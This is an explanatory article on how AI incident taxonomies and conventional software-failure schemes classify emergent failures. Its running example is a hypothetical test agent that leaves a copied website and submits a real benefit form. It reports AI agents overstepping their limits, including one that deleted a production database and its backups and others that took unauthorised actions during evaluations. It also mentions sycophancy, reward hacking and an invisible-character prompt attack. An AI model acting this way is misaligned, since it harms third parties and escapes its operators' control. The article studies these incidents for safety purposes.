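# How AI incident taxonomies classify emergent failures

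## What are AI incidents, incident taxonomies and emergent failures?

An AI incident taxonomy is a set of categories and rules for sorting records of events in which an AI system played a part in some harm. Database editors, regulators and companies use these taxonomies to count failures, compare them and see which ones recur. The practice is young and borrows mainly from aviation safety and cybersecurity. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that human editors build from news reports and other published sources, was inspired by the security industry's catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The AIID held more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

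In an emergent failure, a system behaves in a way that nobody instructed and that no single defective part explains. Such failures are hard to place in an incident taxonomy.

In a hypothetical case, a software firm is testing an AI agent, a language model connected to a web browser so that it can carry out a task in several steps without a person approving each one. The firm has copied a city's housing-benefit website for the test. A tester gives the agent a made-up claimant number and asks it to complete the copy's form for changing the bank account that receives a claimant's payments. The copy's footer still contains the original links, and the agent follows one to the city's real website. It finds the same form there and submits it with the made-up number, which happens to belong to a real claimant.

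A programmer looking for a bug would find little to fix. The browser opened the page the model requested, the real site accepted a correctly completed form, and the model took reasonable steps to complete the form. The footer link is the closest thing to a defect, and the firm would be wise to remove it, but the link can't submit a form by itself, and human testers had ignored it for weeks.

"Misuse" fits no better. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) reserves that word for a person or organisation that intentionally uses AI to cause or facilitate harm, and the tester wanted a harmless trial. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes two categories, "AI under attack" and "misuse or malfunction". Nobody attacked the system, so the stray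 form is a malfunction by elimination, grouped with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and operational failures in critical infrastructure. The label is correct, but it tells an investigator very little.

### Incidents and near misses

Whether an event counts as an AI incident depends on the definition used. There was no consensus definition as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), and the main disagreement is over whether to count events that almost caused harm.

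The AIID records an event as an incident if an AI system is "implicated" in an "alleged" harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Atherton and McGregor's test for "implicated" is whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. The harm need only be "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether the claims are true. Hazards with no qualifying event go into a separate class of "issues".

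The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires harm that has actually occurred. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an incident as an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to health
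- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm is an AI hazard instead. The OECD also classes a near miss, an event that could have led to an incident but did not, as a hazard.

The AIID counts a near miss as "near harm" only if something independent of the system prevented the outcome. Its editors treat an event as near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. An early example of near harm in the archive is Incident 8, in which Uber's autonomous cars ran red lights.

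On a plain reading, the invented case comes out differently depending on what happened after the agent pressed "submit":

| What happened next | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant lost a month's payment | Incident | Incident (financial loss counts as harm to property) |
| A city clerk noticed the false entry and deleted it in time | Incident, as near harm | Hazard |
| The agent's own checking step withdrew the form | Usually not an incident | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
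| The agent made a similar error inside the copy and never reached the real site | Not an incident; at most an issue | Hazard only if the error could plausibly lead to harm |

The classification in the clerk's row may depend on who employs the clerk, because Atherton and McGregor allow an "AI system" to include human operators and organisational workflows. A clerk who works for the city is plainly outside the firm's system. If the firm had assigned its own reviewer to approve the agent's submissions, that reviewer might count as a built-in safeguard, and the same near miss would then not belong in the incident collection.

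*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an OECD monitor that tracks both incidents and hazards in the news, so it can still capture near misses. But anyone who counts only OECD incidents will miss every stray action that somebody caught in time. Both definitions classify events by their outcome. The agent's behaviour is the same in the first two rows of the table, and neither definition depends on whether anyone told the agent to act that way. Legal definitions of reportable incidents set other thresholds.

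### What a taxonomy consists of

Classifying incidents requires first deciding what counts as one incident. If the agent submitted forty forms overnight, the AIID would normally treat that bounded episode as one incident, to which editors can attach any number of news reports. If the same agent did the same thing to another city a month later, the editors could enter a "variant", which is a distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families, and Paeth and colleagues point to the tension between recording one event and recording one for every family. The OECD's monitor starts from clusters of news articles, and an article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become a separate event by mistake. Two archives can therefore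 have different counts of the same kind of failure even when they agree on the facts.

Taxonomies also differ in whether they use categories or fields. A category classifies the whole incident, as Raunak and Cihon's two do. A field is one question that an annotator answers about every incident, such as who acted or what harm followed. AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes several schemes built from fields. One, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, has fields for the responsible entity (human, AI or other), intent and timing. Fields let an annotator describe an event that fits no existing category, but the description may lack detail. For example, "AI, unintentional" applies to both the stray form and a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign.

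Labels also need assignment rules, or two people will apply them differently. *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), presents a general framework that users must specify in much more detail before they can extract anything from actual records. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. If the models classify two of an event's three articles as hazards, the monitor labels the event a hazard. Atherton and McGregor offer misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways to view an incident, so more than one may apply.

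Most schemes also have a residual category for incidents that fit nowhere else. It helps to separate "unknown", where the evidence is missing, from "other", where the evidence exists but the scheme has no place for it. One field in the AI Incident Database that separates harm from near misses has 44 incidents under "unclear/unknown", 41 under "harm caused" and 15 under "near miss". Growth in "unknown" may only reflect poor reporting, but growth in "other" is a sign that the categories are out of date. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a taxonomy of AI methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in that taxonomy.

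### Cause and harm

Sidhu and colleagues divide existing taxonomies into those that classify why an incident happened and those that classify what harm it did. A database can use both kinds at once. A taxonomy of harms would group the stray form with a fraud or a clerk's typing error that led to the same financial loss, although the causes of the three events have almost nothing in common. In-Q-Tel (2026), a US investment body that works with the intelligence agencies, gives a simple example of classification by cause, with an unintentional and an intentional category. The unintentional category covers "unauthorized decisions", data drift (a change over time in the data that a system receives) and user error. The intentional category covers attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data.

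Calling a failure "emergent" is a claim about its cause, so a taxonomy that classifies only harms cannot include this distinction, however detailed its categories are. Causes are also much harder to establish from public sources than harms. Paeth and colleagues found that reports of accidents involving the same model of autonomous vehicle often lack the technical details needed to tell the accidents apart. Someone has to examine the parts to establish that no single one was defective, and newspaper reporters seldom can.

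### Three meanings of "emergent"

In machine learning, "emergent" usually describes behaviour that training produced and nobody specified. Engineers adjust a language model until its outputs score well, and behaviour that raises the score tends to persist whether or not anyone wanted it. For example, if the people who rate answers tend to prefer agreement, a chatbot can end up agreeing with a user's delusions. Raunak and Cihon list this kind of sycophancy among malfunctions, along with reward hacking, in which a system scores highly without doing the intended task.

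The word can also describe a failure that arises from the interaction of parts that each work as designed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, describes a case close to this from 2026. The AI company Anthropic was testing models with instructions that described an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The connection worked normally, and the instructions would have been harmless on an isolated machine, but together they exposed outside organisations. The example fits imperfectly because Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and the harness, the software that runs a model through a test, and the connection itself could be considered the defective part.

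"Emergent", or more often "emerging", can also mean new to the record. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* uses the word this way when it mentions a planned group that would "identify emerging challenges". The first fraud with a cloned voice was emergent in this sense because no earlier record described one.

(Paeth and colleagues use the word for something else again, a harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that it may be invisible in any one of them. That concerns the shape of the harm and leaves the cause open.)

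Novelty differs from the other criteria because it depends on when a failure happened and what the archive already contained, not on how the failure came about. The cloned-voice fraud was novel, but a person intended it and the software worked as designed. A failure can also be emergent without being novel. According to the TechRadar piece, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and its writer's own tally is above 80. To the extent that nobody instructed those actions and no single faulty part explains them, the thirtieth is as emergent as the first, but hardly novel. A taxonomy can therefore classify emergent failures well and still handle novel ones badly. For example, a category for "agent acted without instruction" would cover the thirtieth case but might not cover the next new kind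 of failure.

From here on, "emergent failure" means a failure caused by behaviour that nobody instructed or specified and that no single defective part explains. It may come from training, interaction or both. A novel failure is a kind of failure not yet in the record, whether or not it is emergent.

A sceptic can always object to this definition by saying that the model was the defective part. That objection holds when someone has specified what the model should do. A vision system built to recognise stop signs has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense if it misses one. But much of what a general-purpose agent does has no comparable specification. Even so, distinguishing emergent failures from ordinary malfunctions will require judgement in many real cases. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at PocketOS, a supplier of software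 to automotive businesses, that ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The article mentions no instruction to delete anything, but the chief executive pointed to a blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Anyone who considers that permission the defect will call the event a misconfiguration.

Few schemes use the phrase "emergent failure", and most have their own terms. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that three US agencies wrote of "control incidents" and "uninstructed" actions in October 2026. NIST's road map uses "unintended actions", Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) uses "uncontrollable abnormal behavior", and California's law on frontier models uses "loss of control". These terms overlap but differ in scope. For example, the US agencies exclude actions that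 an adversary's hidden prompt provoked, and California's loss-of-control clause applies only when death or bodily injury results.

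## How do taxonomies for conventional software classify failures, and what do they assume?

Software engineers classified failures long before anyone recorded AI incidents. Their schemes work best when an investigator can trace a failure to a defect, such as an ordinary bug, and remove it.

Suppose the city's real housing-benefit website, the one the agent strayed onto, has such a bug. The programmer who wrote the form for changing a bank account forgot that some people type a space in the middle of the number, so the site stores only the digits before the space. For a year this does no harm because no claimant happens to type a space. Then one of them types "1234 5678", the site stores "1234", and three weeks later her benefit doesn't arrive.

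### Fault, error, failure

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), distinguish three stages in how a system fails. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

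The fault on the city's website is the missing check for spaces. It lay dormant for a year, until the claimant's typing activated it. The error is the shortened number in the database, which stayed latent for three weeks because nobody detected it. The failure came when the payment did not arrive. If a clerk had corrected the number in time, there would have been a fault and an error but no failure.

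The taxonomy then classifies the fault from eight viewpoints. The missing check is a software fault that a person introduced during development. It is inside the system and permanent, meaning it stays until someone removes it, and the programmer neither meant harm nor noticed the mistake. The last viewpoint separates accident from incompetence, and according to the paper, it may take a board of inquiry to decide between them. Eight viewpoints with two answers each would give 256 combinations, of which the paper considers 31 likely. The taxonomy classifies the failure separately. This one is a content failure, because the information was wrong and not merely late, and it is unsignalled, because the site gave no warning.

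The chain repeats from one system to the next. The city's payment system receives account numbers from the website, so the website's failure is an external fault for the payment system. An investigator can therefore trace a failure back through several systems, in the simple case to a line of code.

### Classifying a bug by its repair

Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), which Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, developed at IBM, starts from the other end. The programmer who corrects a defect also classifies it, and the correction determines the type. There are eight types:

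- function: a significant capability is wrong or missing, and the correction needs a formal design change
- assignment: a few lines of code are wrong, such as those that set an initial value
- interface: the program interacts wrongly with other components
- checking: the program fails to validate data before using it
- timing/serialization: the program manages shared or real-time resources badly
- build/package/merge: someone made a mistake in version control or in managing changes
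- documentation: a manual or maintenance note is wrong
- algorithm: a procedure is inefficient or incorrect, but a programmer can rewrite it without a design change

The programmer also notes whether something was incorrect or missing. The city's bug is a missing check.

Chillarege and colleagues classified defects by their repair because a programmer who has just finished a correction knows what it consisted of. They regarded programmers' answers about which stage of development had introduced the defect as opinions. Managers can then compare the mix of defect types with what they would expect at each stage. Function defects, for example, should be rare by the time of system testing. In an IBM component with a troubled history, they had risen to almost half of all defects in the last period of development, a sign that the component needed another design review more than further tests.

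ODC also records a trigger, the condition that lets a dormant fault surface. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) defines each trigger. The claimant's space matches "test variation", in which someone exercises a single function with many different values, including invalid ones. A trigger differs from a symptom because the same space could have crashed the site instead of shortening the number. Chillarege and Bassin classified 2,770 faults that customers encountered during an operating system's first two years of use. Only 720 had triggers that belong to system testing, the last stage before release. The rest had triggers that belong to design reviews, code inspections and tests of individual functions, so more system testing alone would have addressed only about a quarter of the faults.

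The engineers' association IEEE took a more general approach in its *Classification for Software Anomalies* (2009), usually known as IEEE 1044. The standard provides a common vocabulary and a core set of attributes for describing failures and defects, and an organisation can adapt the values of the attributes to the way it develops software. Under this standard, the city would describe the missed payment as a failure and the missing check as the defect behind it. IEEE made the standard inactive in March 2020, so it is now mainly of interest as a record of how the profession classified failures and defects. Chillarege observes in *ODC for Process Measurement, Analysis and Control* that the software industry's notion of a "defect" tends to differ from the textbook one.

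### Cybersecurity incidents

Cybersecurity has its own definition of an incident, which depends much less on finding a defect. The NIST guide *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from a 2014 US statute. An event counts as an incident if, "without lawful authority", it puts or is about to put at risk the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or a computer system. It also counts if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy.

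The missing check would probably not qualify, because the claimant was entitled to change her account number and broke no policy by typing a space. The agent's stray form is more likely to qualify, because it put a false entry into the city's records and nobody had authorised the firm to do that. The statute does not require an attacker, but all seven examples that Nelson and colleagues give involve one, from ransomware to phishing. A city that followed those examples would treat the agent as an intruder.

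That may be the right way to protect the city's records, but it is less useful to the firm, because the definition describes what happened to the compromised system and not why the other system acted as it did. NIST plans separate guidance for each of Raunak and Cihon's two categories, and it will update its existing cybersecurity practices to address attacks on AI.

### What counts as correct behaviour

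Together, the engineering schemes make four assumptions: that a specification defines correct behaviour, that engineers can reproduce the failure, that the fault has a location, and that a repair removes it. All four are hard to apply to the stray form, but they were also hard to apply to much conventional software, so not all of these difficulties are due to AI.

For the bank form, the correct behaviour is obviously to store the number that the claimant typed. Avižienis and colleagues judged failure by what the system was meant to do, and did not assume that a written specification would always define this correctly. They included "specification faults", in which a service complies with its description but its users still find it unacceptable. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and Avižienis and colleagues conceded that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

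An investigator can record the stray form as an omission in the specification, because the firm never wrote down that the agent must stay on the copy of the website. But the same label would fit almost anything else the agent might do, such as emailing the claimant or closing her account, because the firm never prohibited those in writing either.

A payroll program's specification leaves out just as much. It does not forbid the program to write to an employee's landlord, but the omission is harmless because the program can't do so unless someone has written code for it. A general-purpose agent's training and browser let it take many actions that nobody at the firm had to plan. "Omission in the specification" is still a correct label for what goes wrong, but it would cover so many different kinds of failure that it would in effect be a residual category.

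### Reproducing the failure

According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the development faults that remain in large and complex software are "elusive", which means that engineers cannot activate them at will. Activating them takes a rare combination of the program's internal state and the requests it receives. For example, a bug might appear only when two customers save the same record within a few milliseconds of each other while the server is short of memory. The common contrast between AI and "deterministic" software, which does the same thing every time it receives the same input, is therefore too simple.

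In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Tandem Computers, conjectured that most faults in production software are hard to reproduce. He called these faults "Heisenbugs", because they tended to vanish when somebody looked for them, and called solid, reproducible faults "Bohrbugs". Michael Grottke and Kishor Trivedi, in *Fighting Bugs* (2007), later used "Mandelbug" for a fault whose activation is so complex that the program seems to behave at random. Researchers who classified conventional software failures therefore had names for irreproducible ones decades before anyone deployed a language-model agent.

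The agent's failure is also harder to reproduce in practice because its model usually chooses among likely next words partly at random, the websites it visits change, and the company that supplies the model may replace it. A tester could repeat the task a hundred times on an isolated copy and find that the agent follows the footer link in, say, six of them. That rate would be useful, but a report written around a single sequence of steps isn't designed to record it.

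Like other programs, the model would still produce the same output if it had the same weights (the numbers that training has adjusted), input, random choices and order of arithmetic. The more important difference is in what engineers can learn from a replay. Chillarege and Bassin explain that IBM wrote its failure reports so that engineers could recreate the failure to "isolate and diagnose the fault". Replaying the city's bug leads the programmer to the line that drops the last digits, but a perfect replay of the agent would show the model choosing the footer link again through the same long series of multiplications, and no step would be a mistake that a programmer could correct.

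### Failures with no single broken part

The assumption that a fault has a location depends on how far an investigator takes a system apart. Avižienis and colleagues describe a system as a set of components, each itself a system with its own components. The division stops at a component whose inner structure nobody can discern or needs to know. If the firm treats the model as one such component, it can record "fault in the model", which gives the fault a rough location. This repeats the sceptic's objection, and calling the behaviour a fault still requires a specification that the model failed to meet.

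The 2004 taxonomy recognizes that system failures often involve several coexisting faults. It also predicts that some future challenges will come as a surprise, "perhaps as so-called 'emergent properties'", and gives the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* as its example. It has no class for such failures, but other people created one for systems unrelated to machine learning.

Jeffrey Mogul, a computer scientist then at Hewlett-Packard, proposed a taxonomy of emergent misbehaviour in *Emergent (Mis)behavior vs. Complex Software Systems* (2006). It covers misbehaviour that nobody could predict by analysing a system's components one at a time, and its classes describe patterns in the behaviour of the whole system. In thrashing, for example, a system spends its resources switching between tasks and gets little work done. In unwanted synchronisation, components that should act independently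 fall into step. Mogul listed likely causes separately, among them unexpected sharing of resources and decentralised control, so an engineer could classify a failure by its pattern before knowing its cause.

Nathan Bronson and colleagues described a more specific class in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). Suppose a ten-second network fault makes requests to a group of servers time out. The customers' programs send the requests again, as designed. These retries overload the servers, so more requests time out and are retried, and this continues after the network recovers, until someone reduces the load. Bronson and colleagues regard the loop that sustains the overload as the root cause, and the network fault as only its trigger. Retrying usually makes the service more reliable.

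Research on accidents outside computing reached similar conclusions. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "system accident" for one in which several failures interact in a way that the designers did not anticipate and the operators cannot follow at the time. He thought such accidents were unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power plants. These accidents involve broken parts, usually small ones, but no single part explains the outcome.

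In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system. She attributes accidents to a failure to enforce constraints on how the parts behave together, so an accident can happen even when nothing has broken. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The probable explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal for them, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines too early.

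Leveson's approach suits the stray form better than Mogul's patterns or the metastable loop do. Those mostly concern load and timing among many components, and this case involved one agent on the wrong website, with no problem of load or timing. An investigator using Leveson's approach would look for the missing constraint, which is that a test agent must not be able to reach live websites, and then for whoever could have enforced it. That would probably help the firm more than any label for the model. It is less useful to a database editor who has to count similar cases, because missing constraints vary from system to system. Engineers were familiar with failures that no single defective part explains well before 2020.

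### Incidents in generative AI cloud services

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies the conventional approach to services built on large models. The researchers used hundreds of thousands of incident records, dating from June 2020 to February 2024, from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's GPT models for its customers. Company policy kept the exact figures out of the paper. The researchers based their detailed classification on a much smaller set of severe incidents whose root causes had been documented in depth. They also collected incidents from Microsoft's other cloud services for comparison.

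Two of the researchers read the incident reports and built the categories from them. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two people agree completely. Kappa was about 0.9 for each of symptoms, root causes and remedies. That is very high, but it somewhat overstates their agreement because the team labelled the records over several rounds and reported the best one.

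By symptom, 49.8% of the severe incidents were degraded performance and 35.7% were deployment failures, in which a model or its computing resources did not become available. The remaining 14.5% were "invalid inference", meaning that the service ran without a technical error, but the output was poor or a content filter malfunctioned. Only this last group resembles most of the failures in AI incident databases.

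The researchers sorted root causes into infrastructure problems (27.2%), configuration problems (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), incorrect use by customers (14.1%) and operators' errors (12.7%). These categories cover every incident in the set, and none is for the model itself. When a model produced gibberish, for example, the explanation could be a faulty graphics processor. There may have been no severe incidents in those years that came from a model's learned behaviour, but the selection would have hidden them because it excluded incidents without a detailed root cause. If engineers looked for a defective part and found none, the incident was probably left out. The category for incorrect use by customers may include other such incidents, since Microsoft's engineers sometimes responded to unexpected output by advising customers to change their prompts.

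The comparison with other cloud services shows how much harder these incidents were to notice and resolve:

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents reported by monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate (in the study's own units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

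Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% as a sign of systemic gaps in automated monitoring. Part of the gap may reflect how new the services were, and that part should shrink with time. 45.9% of the services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Another part may last longer, because a monitor can only count events such as timeouts or failed requests against a fixed threshold. In the researchers' example, an alarm is raised when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. A fluent but wrong answer counts as a successful request, so this kind of monitor would miss it. Chen and colleagues note that it is often users who report invalid inference. They judge the available automatic detection methods, such as asking a model to assess its own output, to be neither cheap enough nor fully effective.

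The stray form would have passed such a monitor too, because the page loaded and the site accepted the form. This extrapolates from the study, which covers cloud services at one company and ends before agents of this kind were widely used.

### What a repair reveals

In Microsoft's data, code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code. More often they improvised a fix (22.4%) or returned to an earlier version (15.2%), and 19.7% of the incidents resolved without intervention. These figures describe how the immediate damage was stopped, and a proper correction may have followed later. Still, if the maintainers of a database inferred the cause of each incident from the first remedy, they would often get it wrong.

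One of the code changes shows what a repair to a learned system can look like. An attacker could change a language model's response by using characters that are invisible on screen but that the model can still read. The engineers added code that deletes these characters from a user's request. This blocks the attack through user requests but doesn't change the model, which would presumably still follow hidden text that reached it another way.

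ODC is hard to apply here because it uses the repair to identify the kind of mistake someone made, and the firm could prevent a second stray form in several ways. Removing the footer link from the copy corrects a few lines, so the defect type would be assignment. If the firm makes the browser verify each address before opening it, the type is checking. Building a screen on which a person approves every submission adds a capability, so the type would be function. If the supplier retrains the model to be more careful about leaving a test site, none of the eight types fits well. The same failure can therefore be classified differently depending on which repair the firm prefers.

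A city programmer could also fix the bank form in more than one way. She could reject numbers with spaces or remove the spaces before saving, but either fix would supply the missing handling of the same input, in much the same place. Chillarege and colleagues expected programmers to have such choices, but argued that there are only so many distinct ways to fix a defect, "given the programming paradigm". Their list grew from five types to eight between a first trial and later work on large products, partly because the first program had no concurrent processes and so no defects in managing them. Someone could extend it again with types for retraining or for rewriting an agent's instructions, and the newer catalogues of agent failures do add categories. But these types would name the repair without linking it to the mistake, since retraining can suppress a behaviour without anyone finding out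 what produced it.

The main new problem with learned systems seems to be that a failure may not come from any written instruction. Conventional software already has irreproducible bugs, incomplete specifications and failures that arise from the interaction of sound parts. But even in a metastable failure, engineers can read the rule that makes a program retry, see why it sustains the overload and change it. The firm can measure how often the agent tends to treat a live website as part of the test, and can put barriers around that behavior, but there is no written instruction behind it for engineers to find.

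Triggers carry over to learned models better than defect types do. Chillarege and colleagues point out that people can identify a trigger before anyone has corrected the defect. Without understanding the model, the firm could record on the first day that the agent was working on a copy with live links, which is close to ODC's trigger for unusual software configurations. Another ODC trigger, "lateral compatibility", covers products that have to work alongside others of the same generation. In Chillarege and Bassin's data, these faults peaked almost a year after release, probably because customers were installing products that had not existed when IBM ran its tests. An agent on the open web encounters products newer than its tests every day. Triggers are less useful when an agent does something unwanted during a routine task in an ordinary setting. ODC labels this "normal mode", which for conventional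 software usually means that an earlier inspection should have caught the fault, but with a learned model there may have been no faulty line for an inspector to catch.

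## How do AI incident databases record a failure that nobody intended?

People who label incidents in a public database seldom have access to the model, its logs or the test setup, so they often have to guess why a system acted as it did. For the stray form, an annotator could record a financial loss, an unsupervised agent and an unexpected outcome. Each goes in a different field, and no field is specifically for emergent failures.

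The AI Incident Database (AIID) applies three taxonomies to its incidents. The CSET taxonomy mainly describes harm, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) describes technical causes, and the MIT AI Risk Repository taxonomy describes who acted, whether the outcome was expected and what kind of risk it was. None is official. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) wrote that the database does not offer "one canonical source of truth", because reasonable people can have good grounds for classifying the same incident differently. Outside groups contribute the taxonomies and are responsible for them, while the AIID checks their quality and completeness.

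### What harm followed

CSET counts an event as an AI harm only if it has four elements: an entity, such as a person or a company, that suffered or could plausibly have suffered harm; the actual or potential harm; an AI system; and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. If the claimant lost a month's payment, the stray form has all four elements.

The link depends on whether the harm would have happened if the AI had behaved differently. It doesn't require a defect, and CSET expressly includes harm from systems that work as expected. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after maintenance, so CSET does not count the crash as an AI harm. It does count the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the model in Uber's self-driving car struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians. An annotator could therefore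 establish the link for the stray form without knowing why the agent left the copy of the website.

CSET separates tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, such as the lost payment, from intangible harm, such as psychological suffering. For the AIID, CSET's annotators record only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as hate speech, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. They would not record the claimant's distress, which fits none of these categories.

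CSET also has its own test for a near miss, which is whether harm would have occurred without "randomness, luck, or atypical intervention". Suppose the city clerk deleted the false entry during her routine morning check. The AIID's editors would probably still record near harm. A CSET annotator might record only a non-imminent potential for harm, because a routine check is hardly an atypical intervention.

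AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* lists the fields in the second edition of the taxonomy. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and their labels then go through peer review and random quality checks. If the claimant lost the payment, they would probably give these answers, among others:

| Field | Answer for the stray form |
|---|---|
| Did tangible harm occur? | Yes |
| Did the incident affect access to public services? | Yes |
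| How autonomous was the system? | Level 1 |
| Was the AI developed or deployed to do this harm? | No |
| Was the AI interacting with another AI? | No |
| Was this a developer's test in controlled conditions? | Unclear |

At level 1, the highest of three levels of autonomy, the system operates without simultaneous human oversight. At level 2, a person watches the system and can override it in real time. At level 3, the system only provides information to a person, who decides what to do.

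These levels describe how closely people supervise a system, not whether it does what they asked. A trading program that buys exactly the shares its owner specified can operate at level 1, and an agent at level 3 can suggest something that nobody wanted. The field on intended harm doesn't separate emergent failures from other failures either. The correct answer is "no" for both the stray form and a facial recognition system that matches the wrong face.

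The last field in the table is hard to answer because the test began on the firm's own copy and ended on the city's live website. A separate field covers developers' tests in operational conditions, but one sentence of its published definition requires controlled conditions and another excludes them, apparently because someone copied text from the previous field. Arguably the most useful fact about the case is that the barrier between the two settings failed, and an annotator could record this only in the free-text notes.

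The first edition was better suited to emergent failures. As AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* shows, annotators could mark an incident as an "accident" if the harm probably arose from the system acting in an unexpected way, and they did so for 72 of 100 incidents. Another field had three types of cause:

- specification: the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator really wanted
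- robustness: the system became unsafe because of its environment or its inputs
- assurance: nobody could adequately monitor or control the system while it was running

The stray form fits the first type well and the other two fairly well. "Accident" together with "specification" comes closer to an emergent failure than anything in the second edition, which has neither field. One reason for dropping them may be that news reports often lack technical details about the system, a limitation CSET acknowledges.

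### Inferring a technical cause

Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, tried to recover the technical causes that news reports leave out. Their taxonomy, GMF, links three lists: the goals of AI systems (such as "Face Recognition"), their methods and technologies (such as "Transformer Neural Network"), and the technical causes of their failures (such as "Concept Drift"). Annotators work through the lists in this order because a system's goal is nearly always public and its methods often are, but identifying the cause of a failure usually takes expert judgement.

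The annotator marks important passages in the news reports, then must link each label to at least one passage that justifies it. Each label also needs a confidence level. In the AI Incident Database's *GMF*, a "known" failure is one that "almost certainly" contributed to the incident, and a "potential" failure is one that "probably" did. There is no level for a cause that is only possible. The annotator can add comments explaining the reasoning, which matter most when a label rests on expert knowledge instead of a plain statement in the reports.

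Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the method with Incident 72. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic in a Facebook caption, and Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him by mistake. Pittaras and McGregor take the system's goal, "Translation", directly from the reports.

The annotator then searches the AIID for other incidents with the same goal. The results include Incident 59, in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and Incident 216, in which a Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. People who know the field can add what they know about how translation systems work. One news report also mentioned that Facebook had announced a move to neural machine translation. The annotator uses this material to identify two methods, "Neural Network" and "Distributional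 Learning", in which a system learns from patterns in how words occur together.

The annotator classifies the causes last. According to one report, Arabic is particularly difficult for machine translation because it has many dialects. Experts know that systems tend to do badly on languages with little training data and can pick up biases from the data they have. The annotator therefore chooses "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias".

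Both causes are plausible, but the quoted passages do not establish either. None shows that Facebook's system was trained on too few examples of the man's dialect, so "potential" seems the better confidence level for both. GMF covers only technical causes, so it has no place for the decision to arrest someone because of a machine translation. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add the perspectives of people who study human factors and governance.

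Neither cause is a broken part. GMF can record several causes for one incident, which suits emergent failures better than a scheme that requires a single root cause. The first 41 incidents averaged 3.78 causes each. But GMF doesn't record how the causes relate, so readers can't tell whether they had to combine to produce the failure or are rival explanations of it.

Of the common failure labels, "Unsafe Exposure or Access" and "Generalization Failure" seem to fit the stray form best. The first would identify the live link as the problem, and the second would identify the model's treatment of a real website like the copy. An engineer could use either label, but neither shows that the agent acted without an instruction.

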